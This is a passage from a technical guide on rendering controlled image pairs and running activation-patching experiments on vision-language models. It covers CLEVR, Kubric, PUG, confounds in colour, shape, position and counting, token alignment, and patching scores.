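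Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) edited and re-rendered CLEVR scenes in *Measuring CLEVRness*. They trained one model to move the objects so that a second, question-answering model would change its answer even though the correct answer stayed the same. Each CLEVR question comes with a small program that computes the correct answer from the object list. They ran this program on the edited list and rejected the scene if the result was different. A researcher building pairs for patching usually wants the correct answer to change, and can use the same program to keep only the pairs in which it does.

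Mouselinos and colleagues also needed a rule that kept the scene within CLEVR's usual boundaries, because without it their program stretched scenes until the objects were barely visible, which would have tested perception more than reasoning. An edited scene can therefore have a valid specification and still be unlike anything the model has seen. They describe CLEVR as having four colours and two to ten objects, whereas the original paper gives eight colours and three to ten objects. The file `data/properties.json` sets the attribute values that a given copy of the code will draw, and editing it adds new ones.

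The program checks that every object is visible by giving each one a unique flat colour, rendering the scene without lighting to a temporary file, and counting the pixels of each colour. One small change to the code keeps this file instead of discarding it, which provides a mask of the visible part of each object.

Rendering is fast enough for most studies. According to the guide, a 320 × 240 image takes about 4 seconds with default settings on a Titan X, a graphics card from the time of the dataset. Steps 1 to 5 render each scene four times, so a thousand pairs take about four and a half hours on that card. Skipping the second render of the unedited scene for all but a few pairs saves about a quarter of that time.

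Getting CLEVR's old code to run may take longer than rendering the images. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the *CLEVR Dataset Generation* repository as archived and last changed in August 2021. The developers tested the code with Blender 2.78c, and later versions changed the commands available to Python scripts. Installing the old version is probably quicker than adapting the code. All the images need to be rendered in the same version, because another version may render the same scene slightly differently.

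Objects in CLEVR scenes can partly hide one another, a complication that flat drawings can avoid. The program accepts an object if at least 100 of its pixels are visible. When a 320 × 240 image is resized to 224 × 224, those 100 pixels become about 65, or a quarter of the 16 × 16 patch that makes up one image token. The rest of the patch shows whatever is in front of or behind the object. Raising `--min_pixels_per_object` prevents the worst cases. Moving an object can also hide or reveal parts of its neighbours, so two scenes whose specifications differ only in the position of a cube may also differ in the visible shape of a nearby sphere.

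Metal objects are the other complication, because they are reflective. Removing metal from the list of materials avoids most reflections, but it also removes an attribute that researchers might want to study. Rubber objects still cast shadows and bounce some coloured light onto the floor.

Simple scenes like these remain common in research on VLMs. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, used Blender images of two objects, drawn from four shapes and six colours. The model was given a text assigning an item to each colour and asked which item went with an object named by its shape, so it had to find the object's colour in the image. The LLaVA model they tested chose the right item 99.5% of the time in English. Plain solids are evidently familiar enough for a model of this kind to recognise. The researchers note that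 they haven't tested real images, other shapes or more than two objects.

### General 3D tools

CLEVR's code can only draw CLEVR scenes, but other tools let the researcher put almost any 3D model in front of almost any background. *Kubric* (Greff, 2022) presents a Python framework that renders scenes with Blender and moves objects with a physics simulator, and demonstrates it with 13 datasets for tasks from motion estimation to 3D scene reconstruction. Many earlier synthetic datasets lacked masks, camera positions or measurements of motion. Kubric can output all three with the image, so it suits a patching study that needs a mask for every object.

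A Kubric scene is a Python program, so pairs are easy to make. The script sets the camera, lamps, objects and seed, renders, changes one attribute and renders again. But if the physics simulator drops the objects onto the floor before the render, a sphere that replaces a cube can roll away and knock over its neighbour. The result is a correct counterfactual, in Pearl's sense, to the scene before the fall, but it is usually the wrong one for patching because several positions have changed along with the shape. To avoid this, the script can run the physics once, save where everything comes to rest, and edit the saved scene with the physics off.

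Infinigen builds plants, animals, terrain and rooms from mathematical rules with random parameters, rather than placing ready-made models in a scene. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds Using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, 2023) describes a library of such rules for natural objects and scenes, built on Blender. The library includes a converter that turns Blender's visual diagrams of rules into Python code. Each tree can be different, and a researcher can in principle change any number used to generate it.

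It is hard to know which parameter to change. A CLEVR cube has a single "colour" field, but a tree's appearance depends on many parameters for branching, bark and leaves, and no single one controls whether it looks like an oak or looks old. Increasing the number of branches may also change the random draws for the rest of the scene. A researcher could still make a usable pair for patching by saving the finished scene and editing only that, but the edit would have to be simple, such as moving the tree or recolouring its leaves.

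Infinigen also needs the most computing resources of these tools. The example commands in its *Generate lots of data* guide use a machine profile with 64 GB of memory for video, and those in *Configuring Cameras* use one with 256 GB for indoor video. Still images need less, and some settings trade quality for speed. Infinigen makes more sense for questions specifically about natural scenes than for a few hundred pairs of coloured objects.

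### Game engines

Game engines produce realistic images quickly because games have to run in real time. *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, uses the Unreal Engine to make images for machine learning. The user describes the scene in a JSON file, sends it from Python to a running environment, freezes the environment, and receives an image. A 512 × 512 image takes about a second on a V100 graphics card, which is faster than CLEVR's code on older hardware, even though PUG's images are more detailed.

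PUG: Animals, one of the ready-made PUG datasets, is a complete grid like dSprites. Its 215,040 images cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. The developers rendered it in about an hour on 64 graphics cards. Every image has partners that differ in only one factor, for example the same elephant in the same place with a different texture. Subtracting two images that differ only in texture also gives a rough mask of the animal.

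PUG's developers argue that if a model recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause, since the elephant is the same. The elephant is the same in the scene specification, which is a much stronger guarantee than any collection of photographs gives. But changing the background changes everything behind the elephant and, if the museum comes with its own lighting, the light on the elephant's skin too. Patching between the two pictures can establish that certain activations carry the effect of the background, but not whether they respond to the museum's paintings or its lighting.

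The other factors are similarly broad. The four textures are the animal's normal skin, grass, sky and asphalt. Going from skin to grass changes colour, pattern and plausibility at once, and no ordinary word describes the difference. The developers captioned the three sizes as "small", "medium" and "big", and left out the camera orientation, the animal's orientation and the normal texture. A VLM can only report a change if somebody can ask about it, so these factors are harder to use than "red" and "green".

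A researcher who wants to vary other factors can build a new environment by obtaining 3D models and backgrounds, assembling them in the Unreal editor, programming which properties the JSON file controls, and compiling the result. PUG's developers bought some of their models from Epic Games' store. Changing the colour of one cushion is simple if the environment has a setting for it, but otherwise requires going back to the editor. Licences for the engine and models may also limit what the researcher can share, which would make it harder for others to repeat the experiment.

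*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, by Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, demonstrates detailed control over such scenes. They used ThreeDWorld, a platform based on the Unity game engine, to put household objects into a fixed kitchen. They write the image as x = g(θ, ψ, κ), where θ is the one property that varies, ψ is the choice of object models and lighting, and κ is everything else in the kitchen. This is g(z, u) with θ as z and u split into ψ and κ. Their 272,000 images cover 92 object models under 27 lighting conditions. In separate subsets, they rotated the object in 15-degree steps, changed its size, moved the camera around or above it, or slid another object in front of it.

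The result is a large supply of ready-made pairs for pose, size, viewpoint and occlusion, but not for colour. Each 3D model has its own surface, so swapping one cup for another changes shape, colour and material together. Ruiz and colleagues began with 99 3D models and removed 7 for poor quality or inconsistent size. They also dropped the iPod and paintbrush classes because the networks rarely recognised them, which shows that realistic rendering doesn't guarantee that a network trained on photographs will recognise the object.

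Fixing the camera in a game engine doesn't guarantee identical pixels either. In a forum post, *Shaking Camera in Isaac SIM*, a user of NVIDIA's robot simulator reported that 100 images from a fixed camera all differed slightly. This is one unexplained report, and the user's own settings may have been the cause, but engines designed for moving pictures often reuse information from earlier frames, and leaves or water may move between two images. Freezing the scene, as PUG does, prevents this movement. The only way to detect other differences is to render an unedited scene twice and compare the images.

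### Rendered objects on real photographs

One can also keep a real photograph as the background and render only the object. Objaverse, a public collection of several hundred thousand 3D models, provides chairs, shoes, fruit and much else for this purpose. The researcher renders a model on a transparent background and lays it over the photograph. If f is the rendered colour at some pixel, b the photograph's colour there, and α the opacity of the object (1 inside it, 0 outside, and in between along the edges), the final pixel is

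x = α · f + (1 − α) · b

Recolouring the object changes only f, so every pixel with α = 0 is identical in the two images, and α also serves as the mask. The generative editors in the previous section could not ensure that these pixels stayed identical. The photograph is part of u and does not change, so there is no need to reconstruct its lights or camera.

The weakness is that the object doesn't match the lighting in the photograph. It casts no shadow on the table, the kettle doesn't reflect it, and it may be lit from the wrong side. Both images in a pair share these faults, so the faults alone can't explain a difference between the two outputs, but they may make the model process the object unusually. A soft shadow makes the object look more realistic, but the shadow has to stay the same when the object's colour changes and move when the object moves.

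User-made models also come without consistent labels. *Render scenes with Blender*, which places two such objects side by side, needs a table that records which way each object faces by default. A ball has no front, so its entry is empty and "in front of the ball" needs a different definition. The code also rounds the recorded direction to the nearest quarter turn, so a chair turned by 40 degrees gets the same label as an unturned one, though the two look visibly different.

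The same code lets the user set the camera's tilt, pan, height and focal length. In random mode, though, it treats a value of 0 as unset, so a user who asks for a pan of 0 degrees gets a camera from a built-in list, with no warning. Both members of a pair would still get the same camera, but the written record would be wrong. Anyone using a small research tool should save the settings the renderer actually used rather than the ones in the command.

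### Which tool to start with

For colour, shape, position and number, CLEVR's code is the best starting point for most studies. It draws shaded solid objects, its attributes have plain names that a VLM can report, and a saved Blender file keeps the rest of the scene fixed. Flat shapes are better for testing the patching code, and for questions where reflections and shadows would make the result ambiguous. They are also the easiest to place so that each fills whole image tokens. A more realistic tool is worth the extra work when there is already a finding to check, or when the question can't be tested with simple solids, such as whether a model recognises an animal from an unusual angle.

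| Tool | What one can change alone | Camera, lights and seed | Object masks | Image size and cost | Available pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own script for flat shapes | Shape, colour, size, position, number | No camera or lights; the script sets any seed | Paint each shape alone | Any size; milliseconds | Any |
| dSprites | Shape, size, orientation and position of one white shape | Constant | The image is its own mask | 64 × 64; already drawn | Every change of one factor |
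| 3D Shapes | Hue of floor, wall and object; the object's size and shape; orientation | Constant apart from orientation | Subtract two object hues | 64 × 64; already drawn | Every change of one factor |
| Released CLEVR images | Nothing | Camera and lights differ from image to image | Not included | 480 × 320; already drawn | None by design |
| CLEVR code | Shape, size, material, colour, position, number | Saved in the Blender file; a script sets the sampling seed | Keep the temporary flat-colour render | 320 × 240 by default; about 4 seconds on a Titan X | Any |
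| Kubric | Any property that the script sets | Set in the script | Output with the image | Any size; depends on the scene | Any, with the physics off |
| Infinigen | Parameters of its rules, many without a plain name | Set by configuration and seed | Output with the image | Any size; high memory use | Any simple edit to a saved scene |
| PUG: Animals | Animal, background, size, texture, camera orientation | Lighting may change with the background | Subtract two textures | Already drawn; new 512 × 512 images take about 1 second on a V100 | Every change of one factor |
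| Objaverse model on a photograph | Object, pose, size, position, and colour if the model allows it | The photograph is constant; the script sets the object's lights | Opacity of the rendered object | Size of the photograph; only the object needs rendering | Any change to the object |

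## Rendering two images that differ in one attribute

Recolouring the red cube also changes its brightness and the tint of the floor beside it, even when the rest of the specification is fixed. Changing shape, position or number has side effects too. A better choice of scene removes some of these side effects, but others follow from geometry and occur in any scene. The remedy for those is a second set of image pairs in which the side effect is absent or goes in the opposite direction.

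### Colour

The usual formula for the brightness of a pixel on a screen is

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light, from 0 to 1. Full green is therefore about 3.4 times as bright as full red. With flat shapes, the researcher can simply choose a darker green. Image files store the amounts on a curved scale from 0 to 255, on which a green of 148 has almost the same brightness as a red of 255. In a shaded scene, the lamps change the values across the surface, so it is better to average Y over the cube's mask in both finished images and adjust the paint until the averages agree.

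These weights describe human vision, and a network may weight the channels differently. One remedy that doesn't depend on the weights is to render two kinds of pair. The first goes from a dark red cube to a light green cube, and the second from a light red cube to a dark green cube. Components that carry hue should move the answer towards "green" in both. A component that carries only brightness may move it towards "green" in one kind of pair, but should then move it away from "green" in the other.

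Setting the number of diffuse bounces to zero in Blender's Cycles renderer stops the cube from tinting the floor. Moving the objects farther apart weakens any remaining reflections. If the scene must keep its normal lighting, the researcher can run the patch twice, copying only the tokens over the cube the first time and every token whose pixels changed the second time. If the two results agree, the reflected light makes no difference to this answer.

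Perfectly uniform colours are a problem in tasks that compare objects, because a network can solve the task by comparing a single pixel from each. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained ViTs to judge whether two shapes were the same. They drew each pixel's colour from a normal distribution around the intended value, with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and made new draws for each image. This works well for training, but in a rendered pair the noise has to match, just like the renderer's sampling noise, so the script should generate the pattern once, save it and add it to both images.

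### Shape

Replacing a cube with a sphere changes how many pixels the object covers, how long its outline is and what shadow it casts. Resizing the object can't remove all of these differences at once, even with flat shapes. A circle 28 pixels across covers about 616 pixels and has an outline of 88 pixels. A square of the same width covers 784 pixels. Shrinking the square to a width of 24.8 pixels makes the areas equal, but its outline is then 99 pixels long. A circle has the shortest outline for its area, so no square can match both its area and its outline length.

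To reverse the difference in area, the circle can be replaced with a square 22 pixels wide, which has the same perimeter as the circle but covers only 484 pixels. This change decreases the area instead of increasing it, as the 28-pixel square does. A component that carries shape should have the same effect in both kinds of pair.

For solid objects, the mask gives the area, and a script can resize the sphere until it covers as many pixels as the cube did. The script has to repeat this for every scene, because a cube covers more of the picture when a corner points toward the camera than when a face does.

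As with reflections, a patch restricted to the object can leave the old shadow in place. A lamp directly overhead keeps most of the shadow underneath the object, and Blender can also switch off the shadow of a single object. To test whether the shadow matters, one can keep the cube but have a sphere invisible to the camera cast the shadow instead. No real scene looks like that, but any effect of patching between this image and the original must come from the shadow.

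### Position

An object's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera, so a cube that moves from 8 to 10 units away shrinks to 0.8 of its original width and 0.64 of its original area. Moving the cube sideways at a constant distance avoids most of this change in size, and using an orthographic camera, which draws everything at the same scale regardless of distance, avoids all of it. A sideways move can still hide or uncover part of a neighbouring object, which changes that object's mask between the two images.

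The larger problem is that a moved object occupies different tokens. If the cube moves from the left of the picture to the right, copying only the tokens on the right from the counterfactual run produces a mixed run with two red cubes, while copying only those on the left leaves no cube at all. The patch therefore has to include both places. Moving the object by a whole number of tokens also helps, since the squares then contain exactly the same pixels in the new place as in the old one.

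Swapping two objects avoids the duplicates and gaps, because each place holds an object in both images. The swap also preserves the number of objects, their colours and their shapes, as well as their apparent sizes if both are equally far from the camera. Assouel and colleagues used such swaps to find heads that respond to where an object is. Salazar and colleagues needed the same kind of pair for photographs, so they mirrored pictures in which the answer was "left" or "right". Mirroring also reverses the direction of the light, any writing and the objects themselves.

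Objects that differ only in colour are a poor choice for a position swap, because swapping their positions produces the same image as swapping their colours. If a red cube and a blue cube change places, no analysis of the image pair can distinguish the two edits. With a red cube and a blue sphere, the two edits produce different images.

### Number

Psychologists who study how people and animals judge numbers of dots have dealt with this attribute for much longer than interpretability researchers. Their starting point is an identity:

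total area = number of items × mean area of an item

Changing the number of discs also changes at least one of the areas. If the discs are identical, the outline also depends on the number. The table shows what changes when a picture of three discs, each with a radius of 10 pixels, becomes a picture of five.

| Kept constant | Radius of the five discs | Area of each | Total area | Total outline |
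|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each item | 10 | unchanged | up 67% | up 67% |
| Total area | 7.7 | down 40% | unchanged | up 29% |
| Total outline | 6 | down 64% | down 40% | unchanged |

A component that responds to the total amount of black will look like a counting component in pairs with constant item size, but not in pairs with constant total area. A component that responds to item size will look like one only in pairs with constant total area. So the researcher should build both sets and accept a component only if it has the same effect in both. However, the total outline of the items grows with their number in both sets, and vision networks are usually sensitive to edges, so a component that responds to outline could still look like a counting component. A third set with a constant total outline is easy to render and removes this explanation. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical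 visual features in predicting fMRI responses* compares brain responses to dot patterns of all three kinds. In its constant-area patterns, item area has a correlation of −0.89 with the logarithm of the number, so a brain region that tracked item size could easily be mistaken for one that tracked number.

Adding objects also changes the layout. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* defines sparsity as the area of the convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the objects, divided by the number of objects. Extra objects must therefore either enlarge the hull or lower the sparsity. In scenes with three or more objects, one can place the new ones inside the existing hull for half of the pairs and outside it for the other half.

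An alternative to separate sets is to vary everything at once and pull the effects apart afterwards. DeWind, Park and their colleagues describe dot patterns by three independent dimensions: number, size and spacing. Size is the item area multiplied by the total area. Combined with the identity above, this gives

total area = √(number × size)

item area = √(size / number)

If size stays constant while the number rises from three to five, the total area rises by 29% and each item's area shrinks by 23%. This result is halfway between the two simple sets on a logarithmic scale. Spacing combines the extent of the cloud and its sparsity in the same way. *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities* describes how Park and colleagues used the design to show that electrical responses in the human brain depend much more on number than on the other dimensions.

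The design also works for networks. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, people and networks chose which of two images had more dots, and a regression on the logarithms of the three ratios estimated how much each dimension influenced the choice. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* uses the same dimensions with a simple convolutional network. For patching, the regression would predict the effect of the patch instead of the choice. If a component represents number, the coefficient for number should be large and those for size and spacing small.

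None of this proves that a component responds to number itself. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, arranged their dots so that no single visual property indicated the number, but these properties still influenced people's estimates. They argue from this and earlier work that people combine several visual cues. A network could do the same, and a component that combines item size with edge length might pass the test in both simple sets.

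Existing pairs for VLMs are often less controlled. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses images of one to ten black dots with a fixed radius of 4 pixels, so its five-dot images contain 67% more black than its three-dot images. It keeps item size constant but has no second set that keeps total area constant. Huang and Chang's black squares and rectangles could provide both sets with no new shapes. A rectangle three tokens long has the same area as three single squares, so images of one rectangle and of three separate squares differ in number and item shape but not in total area.

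Adding objects to a scene should also leave the existing objects in place. Che and colleagues fixed the random seed for this purpose. A more transparent method is to sample one ordered list of ten positions for each scene, then use the first three for the original image and the first five for the counterfactual.

### Fitting objects to image tokens

To copy the activations for one object, the researcher needs tokens that cover only that object. *Token alignment* means placing objects so that each fills whole image tokens and shares none with another object.

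A ViT with 16 × 16-pixel patches divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A flat red square 32 pixels wide completely fills 2 × 2 = 4 tokens if its edges lie on multiples of 16. Moving it 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down makes it overlap 3 × 3 = 9 tokens. Only the middle token is entirely red, while the four at the sides are half red and the four at the corners are a quarter red.

In general, an object that starts at pixel s and is w pixels wide touches

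⌊(s + w − 1) / P⌋ − ⌊s / P⌋ + 1

columns of squares of width P, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The same formula gives the rows. For the red square, one of the 16 possible offsets gives two columns and the other 15 give three. If a script places it at random, it will fill exactly 4 tokens in only 1 of 256 cases, touch 6 in 30 cases and touch 9 in the remaining 225, or 88%.

When the cube overlaps nine tokens, the researcher has no good choice of which to copy. Copying only the middle token misses three quarters of the red area. Copying all nine also copies the cube's surroundings, including part of the blue sphere if it extends into a corner token.

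Only squares and rectangles, such as the ones Huang and Chang used, can fill their tokens completely. Other shapes, such as circles and hearts, leave the corners of their blocks empty, but it is enough to keep each object inside its own block. Lepori and colleagues drew shapes about 28 pixels wide inside 32-pixel blocks. Each block is one token for a ViT with 32-pixel patches and four tokens for a ViT with 16-pixel patches. For a model with 14-pixel patches, they drew shapes 21 pixels wide inside 28-pixel blocks. The margin let them shift each shape slightly at random without crossing into the next block. Both images in a rendered pair need the same shift.

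In a 3D scene, a script can use the mask to find which tokens the object touches, then move the object slightly until the mask fits its block of tokens. Shadows will usually still fall outside the block. Alignment doesn't matter if the activation patch copies all the image tokens together, as Salazar and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Resizing, cropping and variable grids

Preprocessing can shift an object out of alignment with the 16-pixel squares into which the model divides its input. Many classifiers come with code that scales the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels and cuts out the central square. This code scales a 480 × 320 image, the size of the released CLEVR pictures, by 0.7 to 336 × 224. It then crops 56 pixels from the left and 56 from the right, a third of the picture in total. An object that was 32 pixels wide in the rendered file is now 22.4 pixels wide and no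 longer lines up with the squares.

Cropping removes everything within 80 pixels of the left or right edge of the original file. If the cube stood there, the red and green versions may be identical after the crop, and an image specified with five objects may contain only four. Resizing also blurs each edge across a few pixels, so even a well-placed object slightly affects the neighbouring tokens. The simplest solution is to render at exactly the size the model takes and save the image in a lossless format such as PNG.

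Many VLMs accept images of different sizes and produce more tokens for larger ones. Qwen2.5-VL cuts an image into 14-pixel squares and merges the outputs for each 2 × 2 block, so one image token in its language model covers 28 × 28 pixels. Assouel and colleagues drew shapes 56 pixels wide, so each fits a block of four tokens. Che and colleagues put each dot in the centre of a 28-pixel cell on a 336 × 336 canvas, which gives 12 × 12 cells of one token each. The same canvas suits LLaVA-1.5, which cuts a 336-pixel image into 14-pixel squares without merging them, so each cell contains four tokens. In Qwen3-VL, merged tokens cover 32 × 32 pixels. Since 336 isn't a multiple of 32, the model's own code resizes the image, and most cells then straddle two or more tokens. Che and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, but they copied all image tokens together or the outputs of whole heads, so the misalignment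 shouldn't have affected their results.

Both images in a pair must produce the same token grid. A 336 × 336 image gives Qwen2.5-VL 12 rows of 12 tokens, while an image 28 pixels wider gives 12 rows of 13. The twentieth token is then seventh in its row instead of eighth, and every word of the question comes 12 places later in the wider image's sequence. Copying activations by index therefore puts them in the wrong places without raising an error. Plotting software that trims empty margins can cause this, because the trimmed size depends on where the objects are. One line of code can check for the mismatch by comparing the grid dimensions that the image processor returns for the two images.

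Some VLMs also process a large image twice, as a small overview and as several enlarged tiles. The cube then appears in two groups of tokens, so patching only one group leaves the cube red in the other.

### Checks before patching

The first check is to subtract the two images and list the tokens that changed. This should use the images as the model receives them, after resizing and cropping. In Python, with both images as arrays of whole numbers from 0 to 255:

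```python
def changed_tokens(x, x2, side=16, threshold=0):
    diff = abs(x2.astype(int) - x.astype(int)).max(axis=2)
    rows, cols = diff.shape[0] // side, diff.shape[1] // side
    blocks = diff.reshape(rows, side, cols, side).max(axis=(1, 3))
    return [(r, c) for r in range(rows) for c in range(cols)
            if blocks[r, c] > threshold]
```

For each square, the function finds the largest difference across all pixels and colour channels. It converts the values to `int` before subtracting because 8-bit image arrays can't hold negative numbers, so 10 − 20 would come out as 246. For the aligned flat cube, the list should have four entries. In a 3D scene, extra entries beside the cube are probably shadow or reflected light. Extra entries all over the picture usually mean that the camera, a lamp or the rendering noise has changed.

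An entry's token number is its row times the number of columns, plus its column, plus one if a CLS token comes first. Some VLM encoders list the squares in groups of four instead of row by row. A quick test of the order is to paint one square of a blank image and see which of the encoder's input tokens changes.

The next step is to run the function on two renders of the same specification. If it returns an empty list, the threshold can stay at zero. Otherwise, the largest difference across a few repeated renders can serve as the threshold. Patching between two of these renders also shows how much the renderer's noise alone can change the output, because the specification is the same.

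The third check is whether the model answers correctly for both images, as Salazar and colleagues required. Otherwise the gap between the two unpatched runs may be close to zero, and a score that divides by it is meaningless. The check also removes lucky guesses. Without any image, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 24 to 25% of their questions about coloured shapes correctly, about what guessing among four answers gives. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both images in a pair, and since the correct answers differ, it gets at least one wrong.

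The rule that a model must answer correctly for both images in a pair excludes no pairs when the images are easy. Qwen3-VL-4B answered all the questions about coloured shapes correctly, compared with 56% of the questions about where an object was in a photograph. The rule excludes more pairs when the task is counting. In tests by Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the black dots correctly in 76% of images and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 24%. If the errors in the two images of a pair were independent, 58% of the pairs would remain for Qwen and 6% for LLaVA. These would mostly be pairs with few dots, because small numbers are easier to count. A study should therefore report how many pairs it dropped and at which numbers, and limit its conclusions to cases that the model can solve, since the mechanism behind a wrong count may be different.

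Finally, the pairs should be balanced, so that each colour, shape and position appears equally often and each change occurs in both directions. If the cube on the left always turns from red to green and the cube on the right always turns from green to red, a component that responds to position will appear to encode colour. *Getting to the Point* (2026) balanced its counting images across 9 numbers, 24 types of object and 3 layouts, which gave 648 source images. It paired each one with 8 images that showed the same type of object in a different number, for a total of 5,184 pairs. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) varies the shape and colour of the objects and the colour and texture of the background, which are the properties to balance in pairs for counting. The pairs have to be balanced, or at least rechecked for balance, after the check on correct answers, because that check may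 remove far more yellow objects than red ones.

### How the change spreads

The list of changed tokens is complete only at the network's input. Global attention in a ViT gives every token a nonzero weight, so after the first layer, even a token over an empty corner of the floor changes slightly when the cube turns green.

How soon these changes become large depends on the model. In a CLIP model that Lepori and colleagues trained to compare shapes, the tokens of an object attended mostly to each other in the first six layers, with a peak at layer 3. Attention to the other object peaked at layer 6, and the background took over after that. A ViT that they trained from scratch showed no such order. To see the spread in a particular model, one can compute

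d(k) = ‖h̃(k) − h(k)‖ / ‖h(k)‖

for every token k at every layer, where h and h̃ are the activations from the original and counterfactual runs. Drawn as a picture, the values show the outline of the cube at the input and a more diffuse pattern later on. A large d(k) only means that the token changed, not that later layers use the change.

Image tokens have already been through dozens of attention steps in the vision encoder when they reach the first layer of a VLM's language model. Most layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder restrict attention to small windows, which slows the spread of information across the image, but a few layers use full attention and connect the entire image. Patching the language model's tokens that cover the cube therefore tests what the encoder has stored at those positions, which may include information about the sphere.

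Each token at the encoder's input depends only on its own square of the image and its position, so copying four aligned tokens has exactly the same effect as pasting the four matching squares of one image into the other. Comparing this effect with that of the same patch at the language model's input shows how much information the encoder has moved between tokens.

The difference continues to spread in the language model, where each token can attend only to earlier ones. The question usually comes after the image, so the activations at its tokens differ between the two runs despite identical wording, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out. Activations at tokens before the image can't differ. Che and colleagues found that patching the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, had a negligible effect. They take this as partial confirmation that information about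 the count flows directly from the image tokens to the end of the prompt. But the system prompt normally comes before the image, and in that case patching it can't have any effect, however the model counts.

An object's own tokens can remain important even when information about it spreads. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a VLM that counted black stones with perfect accuracy. Replacing the encoder's output tokens for three stones with background lowered the answer by exactly three every time, so the evidence for each stone was still at its own position after the encoder. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's ViT, by contrast, information about the count had spread to the tokens of other objects.

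Copying every image token except the ones over the cube tests directly which of these holds for a given model. If the answer stays "red", the cube's colour reaches the answer mainly through its own tokens. If it changes to "green", enough colour information has spread to the other image tokens to decide the answer, and patching the cube alone will understate how much colour information the layer contains.

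## Running and scoring the patch: experiments on object count

Several research groups have patched models that count objects in drawn images. Counting suits the method because the answers are ordered. If a patch from a picture of five dots into a picture of two makes the model answer "three", it has moved the answer part of the way towards five. Colour answers such as "red" and "green" have no natural halfway point. Once the pair of images has passed its checks, the researcher must choose which tokens to copy, at which layers and in which direction, and how to measure the result.

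### Which tokens and which layers

Suppose one image shows a black square, and the other shows the same square in the same place plus a rectangle. The tokens over the rectangle differ between the two runs from the start, so copying them tests whether the model still takes the rectangle's contribution from those tokens. The token over the square is identical in both runs at first, so copying it can have an effect only if the network has brought in information from other tokens. Copying the CLS token, or the last prompt token in a VLM, tests whether the count has reached the position from which the model answers. Patching all the image tokens together first, and splitting them into smaller groups only at layers where that patch works, saves time.

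Copying every token's activations at one layer must reproduce the other run's answer, except in models such as Qwen3-VL that add image features at several layers. This is a useful test of the code but provides no information about the model.

Researchers usually choose a layer by patching each one in turn and plotting the effect. Che and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of dot images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. Copying all the image tokens changed the answer reliably before layer 15 and much less from there on. Copying the last prompt token had a growing effect from layer 15, which peaked at layer 23. Both curves are needed to show that the count moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token.

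Overwriting the same tokens at every layer at once is a different experiment, because it prevents those tokens from taking in any information from the run being patched. It therefore shows which source the model follows when two sources disagree, but not at which layer the information moved.

The wording of the question can also change where an effect appears. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt makes scoring easier, since the model replies with one of a few known words, but Salazar and colleagues found that it also changed how Qwen3-VL-4B recognised objects. Accuracy was about the same with either prompt, but copying the question's text tokens had a substantial effect at several layers when the answers were listed and no effect at any layer when the question was open. Layer numbers from studies with different prompts are therefore hard to compare.

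### Which direction

After a patch at one layer, the later layers process a mixture of the chosen tokens from one image and all the other tokens from the second. Patching in the reverse direction gives the opposite mixture, and the two directions test different things.

Copying the chosen tokens from the counterfactual run into the original run tests *sufficiency*. If the model then gives the counterfactual answer, those tokens were enough to produce it, even though everything else came from the original run. To test *necessity*, the same tokens are copied from the original run into the counterfactual run. If the model no longer gives the counterfactual answer, the tokens that were replaced were necessary for it. At a single layer, this second patch produces the same mixture as copying all the other tokens from the counterfactual run into the original run.

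The two tests can disagree. Suppose two tokens each hold the count, and the later layers use the higher number. Copying one of the tokens from a two-object run into a one-object run gives "two", so either token is sufficient. Copying one from the one-object run into the two-object run changes nothing because the other token still holds "two", so neither token is necessary. If the later layers used the lower number, both results would reverse. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss these tokens in one of the two cases.

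Both images in a rendered pair are intact, so the label "clean" is arbitrary, and usage varies. Che and colleagues copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, while Huang and Chang copied in both directions. It is safer to state which image the activations came from and which run received them.

Researchers also test necessity without a second image, by blocking attention to certain tokens. This can make a route that the model normally uses look unnecessary, because the model may have another one. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image tokens, models that normally get the object's identity directly from the image got it through the question's text tokens instead and still answered correctly.

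### Measuring the effect

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summed over all possible answers b.

Let y be the correct answer for the original image and ỹ the correct answer for the counterfactual. The *logit difference* is

D = z(ỹ) − z(y) = ln( P(ỹ) / P(y) )

It is positive when the model prefers the counterfactual's answer. The *causal mediation score*, which Assouel and colleagues averaged over 50 samples for each kind of pair, is the change that the patch makes to this difference:

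s = D(patched run) − D(original run)

The *restoration score* used by Salazar and colleagues is based on probabilities and divides by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

R = [ P(ỹ | patched) − P(ỹ | original) ] / [ P(ỹ | counterfactual) − P(ỹ | original) ]

Suppose the counterfactual's answer has a probability of 0.02 on the original image, 0.92 on the counterfactual and 0.65 after patching. The restoration score is (0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. For the other two measures, suppose also that the model gives no probability to any third answer, so y has probabilities of 0.98, 0.08 and 0.35.

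| Measure | Patch with no effect | Patch in the example | Patch that reproduces the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3.89 | 0.62 | 2.44 |
| Causal mediation score | 0 | 4.51 | 6.33 |
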